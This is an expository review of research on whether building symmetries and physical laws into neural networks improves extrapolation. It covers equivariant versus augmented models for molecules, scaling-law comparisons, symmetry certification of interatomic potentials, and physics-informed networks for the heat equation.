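A network that learns a symmetry from transformed training examples can extend it to larger transformations than those it was trained on. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to sort three-dimensional shapes into ten categories. They applied only small rotations, shifts or changes of scale during training, then tested it on larger ones from a separate range. Its answers remained largely stable, though it handled shifts less well than rotations, and rotations less well than changes of scale. A simpler network called DeepSets, which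 processes each point of a shape separately before combining them, did little better than chance after large shifts.

The transformer's design partly explains this. It compares two points $x_i$ and $x_j$ through a score proportional to $x_i^\top B x_j$, where $B$ is a learned matrix. Rotating both points changes the score to $x_i^\top R^\top B R\, x_j$. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the two rotations cancel and the score does not change. Training therefore only has to push $B$ towards this form, or at least preserve the differences between scores. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that the scores stayed nearly constant under rotation in networks trained on rotated shapes.

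Transformations that change angles, such as shearing, were much harder. They needed many more copies, and accuracy was still lower. On the shape data, combining rotations with shifts was also harder than either alone. This is good evidence that augmentation can support extrapolation, but success depends on a network whose structure already suits the symmetry. The experiments also used a very small network and a classification task, which demands less precision than predicting forces.

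### When objects have a usual orientation

Enforcing a true symmetry can reduce accuracy on familiar data. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* that most theory assumes that all orientations are equally common, whereas many datasets store their objects in a preferred one. To measure this, they train a classifier to distinguish original examples from randomly rotated ones. If all orientations are equally common, no classifier can beat 50% accuracy. If an object could appear in $r$ orientations but always appears in the same one, the best possible accuracy is $1 - 1/(2r)$, which is 87.5% for four orientations. By this test, the orientations in several standard collections of molecules and shapes were far from uniform.

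An unconstrained model can use an input's orientation to help predict the output. Lawrence and colleagues prove that augmentation can then increase the error in ridge regression, even when the true function is invariant. This happens when features that change under the symmetry are strongly correlated with features that do not.

For example, suppose the output equals an input $u$ that stays the same when the object is flipped. A second input $v$ equals $u$ throughout the training data but changes sign under the flip. The ridge penalty $\lambda$ equals the sum of the squared values of $u$. Adding flipped copies to the training data has the same effect as dropping $v$. The errors below are in multiples of the mean square of $u$.

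| Model | Fitted coefficients | Error, usual orientation | Error, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses $u$ and $v$ | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Uses $u$ only | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The extra input partly offsets the shrinkage, so the unconstrained model has lower error than the symmetric model in the usual orientation but much higher error in the flipped one. A benchmark whose test objects share the training orientations would favour the model that extrapolates worse. Comparing average test errors may therefore reveal little about how much symmetry helps outside the training distribution.

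### Does the advantage survive scale?

A common view is that built-in symmetry helps when data are scarce and stops mattering once a model is large enough. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested it on a collection of 34 million molecules. They trained four kinds of network at many sizes and fitted the error on held-out molecules with

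$$L(N, D) = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of atoms seen in training. Larger exponents mean that the error falls faster.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to $ND$. If a budget $C$ is split so that $N$ grows as $C^a$ and $D$ as $C^{1-a}$, the two terms fall as $C^{-a\alpha}$ and $C^{-(1-a)\beta}$. The slower one dominates, so the best split makes the two rates equal. That gives $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the error falls as $C^{-\gamma}$ with

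$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Fitting $\gamma$ directly to the best result at each budget gave similar values, shown in the table. The last column follows from these values, since halving the error takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times as much compute.

| Network | Rotational symmetry | $\beta$ (data) | $\alpha$ (size) | $\gamma$ (compute) | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
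| Unconstrained | Not built in | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Built in, using vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The gap between the first and last rows grows with scale, which contradicts the common view. Equivariant networks often use GPUs less efficiently, but the ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of arithmetic operations.

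Symmetry cannot explain the whole gap, however. The last three networks all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their compute exponents differ by more than a factor of two. The exponent of eSEN also rose when the researchers gave it more detailed geometric features, although the simpler version was already equivariant. Moving from the unconstrained network to EGNN, which adds the symmetry but only simple features, raised the exponent by just 0.03. These results suggest that equivariant designs let a network use rich geometric information efficiently, and that this matters more than the guarantee of rotational symmetry itself.

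They also added a penalty to the unconstrained network for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. This is a soft preference of the kind Wilson recommends in place of hard constraints. It left the compute exponent unchanged, but each training step took about six times as much compute. At a fixed compute budget, this means roughly 29% more error, because $6^{0.14} \approx 1.29$. The rotated copies were much more useful when data were scarce. With only 1% of the molecules, repeated 100 times, the unconstrained network began to overfit. Adding rotated copies restored its earlier rate of improvement, though the gap to eSEN still kept growing.

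All these errors were measured on molecules from the same collection as the training data, so they reflect in-distribution accuracy. The claim that the gap will keep growing is itself an extrapolation from a parametric model. It assumes that the power laws continue and the errors never level off, though every network in the study had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

An earlier scaling study by Brehmer and colleagues, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2025), was more favourable to unconstrained networks. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, it found that unconstrained networks with augmentation could match equivariant ones given enough training. It also found that unconstrained networks gained more from extra parameters, the opposite of the result for molecules. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other, but their differing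 results are a reason not to apply either set of exponents to other problems.

### Teaching a transformer how rotations act

A penalty can encourage symmetry without simply repeating the task on rotated copies. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a transformer called TransIP with the extra term

$$\big\|h(RX) - T(R, h(X))\big\|^2.$$

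Here $h(X)$ is the network's internal representation of a molecule, and $T$ is a second, small network that predicts how rotating the molecule changes that representation. The representation may change when the molecule rotates, but only in a way $T$ can predict.

TransIP was compared with the same transformer trained with data augmentation. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom and force errors in meV per ångström.

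| Training molecules | Force error, TransIP | Force error, augmentation | Energy error, TransIP | Energy error, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 255 | 600 | 58 | 120 |
| 4 million | 147 | 180 | 22.3 | 23.5 |

With four times the data, the energy gap almost closed and the force gap shrank substantially, as we would expect if data can replace an assumption about symmetry. But larger versions of the augmented transformer did worse than the smallest one, and the largest had a force error of 485. That suggests a training problem, so the comparison may understate the benefit of augmentation.

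Elhag and colleagues also trained TransIP for much longer and compared it with equivariant networks. The largest version had a force error of 14.7, compared with 6.8 for the best equivariant network. Its energy error was 1.6, compared with 1.1 for the best equivariant network and 1.9 for a small eSEN model. It was about 1.7 times as fast as a small eSEN model. In these longer runs, TransIP received the distances between atoms as additional inputs. Distances do not change under rotation, so part of the symmetry was now built into the features.

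The experiment tests extrapolation because the test molecules had chemical compositions absent from the training data. But rotational symmetry guarantees extrapolation only to new orientations, so any benefit on new compositions must be indirect, for instance because the network uses less of its capacity to learn about orientation.

### How symmetric are trained models?

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, measured symmetry directly in 64 pretrained models. For each of ten elements they rotated a cluster of 13 atoms to eight random orientations and recorded the average changes $d_E$ in the energy and $d_F$ in the forces, after turning the forces back. The score is

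$$S = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_E}{1\text{ meV}} - \frac{d_F}{1\text{ meV/Å}}\right),$$

averaged over the elements, so perfect symmetry scores 1. Most models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98. Three families that learn the symmetry from data, called PET, ORB and AllScAIP, scored close to zero.

That contrast may be less dramatic than it looks. A score that rounds to 0.000 implies only that the two changes add up to more than about 5 for every element. A total of about 5 is similar in size to the best force error in Elhag and colleagues' comparison. A deviation a hundred times larger would also round to 0.000, so the score shows that the learned symmetry is inexact but not how much harm this does.

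Hänseroth and Dreßler found that a built-in symmetry ensures consistent predictions only under the operations it covers. Some architectures build in symmetry under rotations but not reflections. DPA-4-Pro, for example, scored 0.99 for rotations but 0.04 on a separate test for reflections. Other models without built-in reflection symmetry had learned it almost perfectly, so models can learn it during pretraining but don't reliably do so. Averaging the predictions for a structure and its mirror image restores the symmetry but doubles the compute needed to run the model.

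In their most useful experiment for extrapolation, they fine-tuned MACE, a model with built-in rotational symmetry, in three ways on 572 calculations for a single material, molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. Simply retraining all the weights gave the lowest force error on held-out configurations of that material. They then used each version to simulate a related sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin. The original model and the other two fine-tuned versions completed 10,000 steps. In the simulation using the version with the lowest force error, the crystal heated to almost 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140.

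That version still passed the rotation test to numerical precision. Retraining had damaged its predictions for arrangements of atoms outside the narrow dataset, and the symmetry did not limit that damage. Two methods avoided the problem. One froze the original weights and trained a few added ones, and the other continued training on some of the original data. Both preserved what the model had learned about other materials, which this kind of extrapolation needed.

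### A differential equation in the loss

Many physical laws are differential equations. A physics-informed neural network adds the squared violation of such an equation to its training loss. For the temperature $u(x,t)$ along a rod, the heat equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how quickly heat spreads. If the network's prediction is $\hat u$, the loss is

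$$w_1\,\overline{(\hat u - u)^2} + w_2\,\overline{\left(\frac{\partial \hat u}{\partial t} - \kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 \hat u}{\partial x^2}\right)^{2}} + \text{penalties for the start and the ends of the rod}.$$

The first average is over the measurements, and the second is over chosen places and times, called collocation points, where the analyst needs no measurements. Long before these networks, Heckman and Ramsay's spline penalties did much the same for equations with one variable.

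In the doctoral thesis *Physics-informed machine learning*, Doumèche (2025) treats the differential equation as a prior on the unknown function and shows that, for linear equations, the penalised problem is a form of kernel regression, in which the equation helps determine which inputs count as similar.

Extrapolation depends heavily on where the collocation points are placed. If they stop where the measurements stop, the loss does not depend on the network's later predictions, so the law has no direct effect on them. Placing points in the later period extends the penalty to it, but the law alone may still allow many continuations. For example, a rod at a uniform 20 degrees and a rod at a uniform 80 degrees both satisfy the heat equation, so the network also needs the temperature at some moment and the conditions at the two ends.

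### Conditions that hold exactly

A penalty reduces violations but rarely eliminates them. Suppose a pipe carries 10 litres a minute into a junction with two outlets, and a network predicts outflows of 6.3 and 4.1. These add up to 0.4 too much. Choosing new values $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$(a - 6.3)^2 + (b - 4.1)^2 + \lambda(a + b - 10)^2$$

leaves a violation of $0.4/(1+2\lambda)$. That is 0.019 for $\lambda = 10$ and 0.0002 for $\lambda = 1{,}000$, but never zero. A very large $\lambda$ also makes training difficult. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the objective curves 2,001 times more sharply in the direction that changes the total than in the direction that shifts flow between the outlets. Steps small enough for the first direction make very slow progress in the second.

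In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025) describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and physical fidelity that requires careful tuning. They add that small violations can accumulate when engineers connect models of many parts of a chemical plant. They instead use a final layer that moves the network's output to a nearby point satisfying all the constraints. In the pipe example, it would subtract 0.2 from each outflow and return 6.1 and 3.9. They report that networks with this layer met the constraints to numerical precision and predicted better than ordinary networks and networks with penalties.

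The layer enforces exact balance for any input, even one far outside the training range. But balance does not make the split correct, since outflows of 9 and 1 also add up to 10. And if the pipe leaks, the layer will enforce the wrong total even when the measurements clearly contradict it.

For fixed temperatures at the ends of a rod, no correction layer is necessary. Scale the position $x$ to run from 0 to 1 and the temperature so that the cold end is 0 and the hot end is 1. Then write the prediction as

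$$\hat u(x,t) = g(x) + h(x)\,N(x,t), \qquad g(x) = x, \quad h(x) = x(1-x),$$

where $N$ is an ordinary network. Since $h$ is zero at both ends, the prediction there equals $g$, which is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, whatever $N$ does. The straight line $g(x) = x$ is also the temperature that the rod eventually reaches, so the network only has to learn the departure from it.

A model can also conserve energy exactly. Forces conserve energy if they are the slope of a single energy function, so a potential can predict the energy and differentiate it instead of predicting the forces separately. Hänseroth and Dreßler compared a version of ORB that differentiates the energy with one that predicts forces separately. On a test of whether forces match the slope of the energy, the first scored 0.82 and the second 0.21. If they don't match, atoms can gain energy by moving round a closed loop, and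 this error may build up over a long simulation.

### The heated rod

Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, tested extrapolation in time using the heat equation for a one-metre rod. The rod starts at 20 degrees, and one end jumps to 80 degrees at time zero. They trained networks on temperatures from 100 to 900 seconds and tested them at times slightly before and after that range.

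The plain physics-informed network failed at 90 seconds, explaining only 60% of the variation in temperature along the rod. Yadav and colleagues attribute this partly to the temperature beside the hot end, which changes so fast near time zero that the violation of the equation is hard to minimise. They also say that the penalty on the end temperatures leaves small errors there, which spread inward through the equation. They therefore replaced time with its logarithm, fixed the end temperatures exactly with the formula above, and introduced the difficult early times gradually during training.

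The table gives average errors on the scale from 0 to 1. The recurrent networks step through time without using the heat equation in their loss. The last row is a simple benchmark, calculated from the exact solution of the stated problem, that repeats the temperatures at the nearest edge of the training period.

| Method | Error at 90 seconds | Error at 910 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain physics-informed network | 0.0588 | 0.0284 |
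| Modified physics-informed network | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| Plain recurrent network | 0.0239 | 0.0105 |
| Modified recurrent network | 0.0060 | 0.0038 |
| Repeating the nearest training temperatures | 0.0018 | 0.0006 |

The modifications reduced the physics-informed network's error at 90 seconds almost sixtyfold. Even so, repeating the temperatures from 900 seconds would have beaten every network at 910 seconds. At 75 seconds it would have had an error of about 0.0048, compared with 0.0072 for the modified physics-informed network. These test times are too close to the training period to show that a network has learned to extrapolate. (The benchmark uses the starting temperature that the paper states, because the series it prints for the exact solution does not match that temperature, apparently through a misprint.)

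Predicting the earlier times may also not count as extrapolation. The modified network's loss included the known temperatures at time zero and enforced the heat equation between then and 100 seconds, so the target at 90 seconds lay between two times about which the network was given information. This is a legitimate use of prior knowledge and probably the main attraction of these networks, but it is easier than predicting from the later measurements alone. Yadav and colleagues tested the three modifications together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the exact end conditions contributed.

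The plain network had the correct law in its loss but did worse than a recurrent network without it. A true law can help only if training finds a solution that respects it, and Doumèche notes that adding physical knowledge often makes a model harder to optimise and increases the computation it needs.

### When small violations grow

Some extrapolations remain difficult even with the correct law. Heat flow smooths out detail, so running it backwards magnifies detail, including measurement errors. The rod's temperature pattern can be written as a sum of waves, where wave $n$ has $n$ half-waves along the rod. Going back from 100 seconds to time zero multiplies an error in wave $n$ by $e^{0.001\,n^2\pi^2}$, which is 52 for $n = 20$ and about 7 million for $n = 40$. Running the equation forwards shrinks these errors by the same factors, so later temperatures are much easier to predict than earlier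 ones.

The effect of slightly violating a law therefore depends on the law. The function $e^{-t}$ satisfies both $u' = -u$ and $u'' = u$. Suppose a network starts with exactly the right value and slope but violates whichever equation it was trained on by a constant 0.0001. Its error $e(t)$ then grows as follows.

| Equation in the loss | Error at time $t$ | Error at $t = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u' = -u$ | $0.0001\,(1 - e^{-t})$ | 0.0001 |
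| $u'' = u$ | $0.0001\,(\cosh t - 1)$ | 1.1 |

The true value at $t = 10$ is 0.000045. With the second equation, a violation that would look negligible during training makes the prediction wrong by a factor of more than 20,000, because $u'' = u$ also allows solutions that grow like $e^t$ and the violation introduces one.

The same calculation applies when the network satisfies its equation exactly but the equation is slightly wrong. If the real process satisfies $u'' = u + 0.0001$ and the model assumes $u'' = u$, the size of the error is again $0.0001\,(\cosh t - 1)$. Doumèche's framework allows for such modelling error, because measurements can partly override the equation. Beyond the data, as with the spline penalties, there are no measurements to correct the equation, so the accuracy of extrapolation depends on whether the equation damps errors or amplifies them.

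### Do data and compute make structure unnecessary?

The case against built-in structure goes back to 2019, when the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with enough computing power tend to overtake methods that encode human knowledge. In a prominent example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry built into its architecture, but its successor AlphaFold 3 dropped this and relied on augmentation. Elhag and colleagues' results also support this case, because a faster and more general network came close to equivariant ones on energy. Santos-Escriche and colleagues add that exact symmetry can be too restrictive when the real symmetry is only approximate, for example because of noise.

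Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that equivariant networks improved faster with data, size and compute than networks without built-in symmetry. This is the best evidence that the advantage of structure does not come only from a shortage of data, since such an advantage should have shrunk as data grew. Equivariant networks also remained clearly better at predicting forces in Elhag and colleagues' longest runs, and the symmetries that large pretrained models learned were still measurably inexact.

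Both sides argue mostly from in-distribution accuracy or from new chemical compositions, where the symmetry guarantees nothing. An equivariant model is guaranteed to respect the symmetry on unseen orientations, while a model trained on rotated copies of the data does so only approximately, though more copies can improve the approximation. The better choice depends on how much precision the application needs and how much speed matters.

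Rotations are also an unusually favourable case for learning from data. Finding the correct answer for a rotated molecule takes almost no computation, and the possible orientations form a limited set that enough rotated copies can cover. Augmentation therefore removes the need to extrapolate. An engineer predicting a reactor's behaviour at an untested temperature cannot generate correct answers this way unless the relevant law is already known well enough to simulate it. The success of unconstrained networks with rotations is therefore weak evidence that more data from the tested range could replace a physical law outside it.
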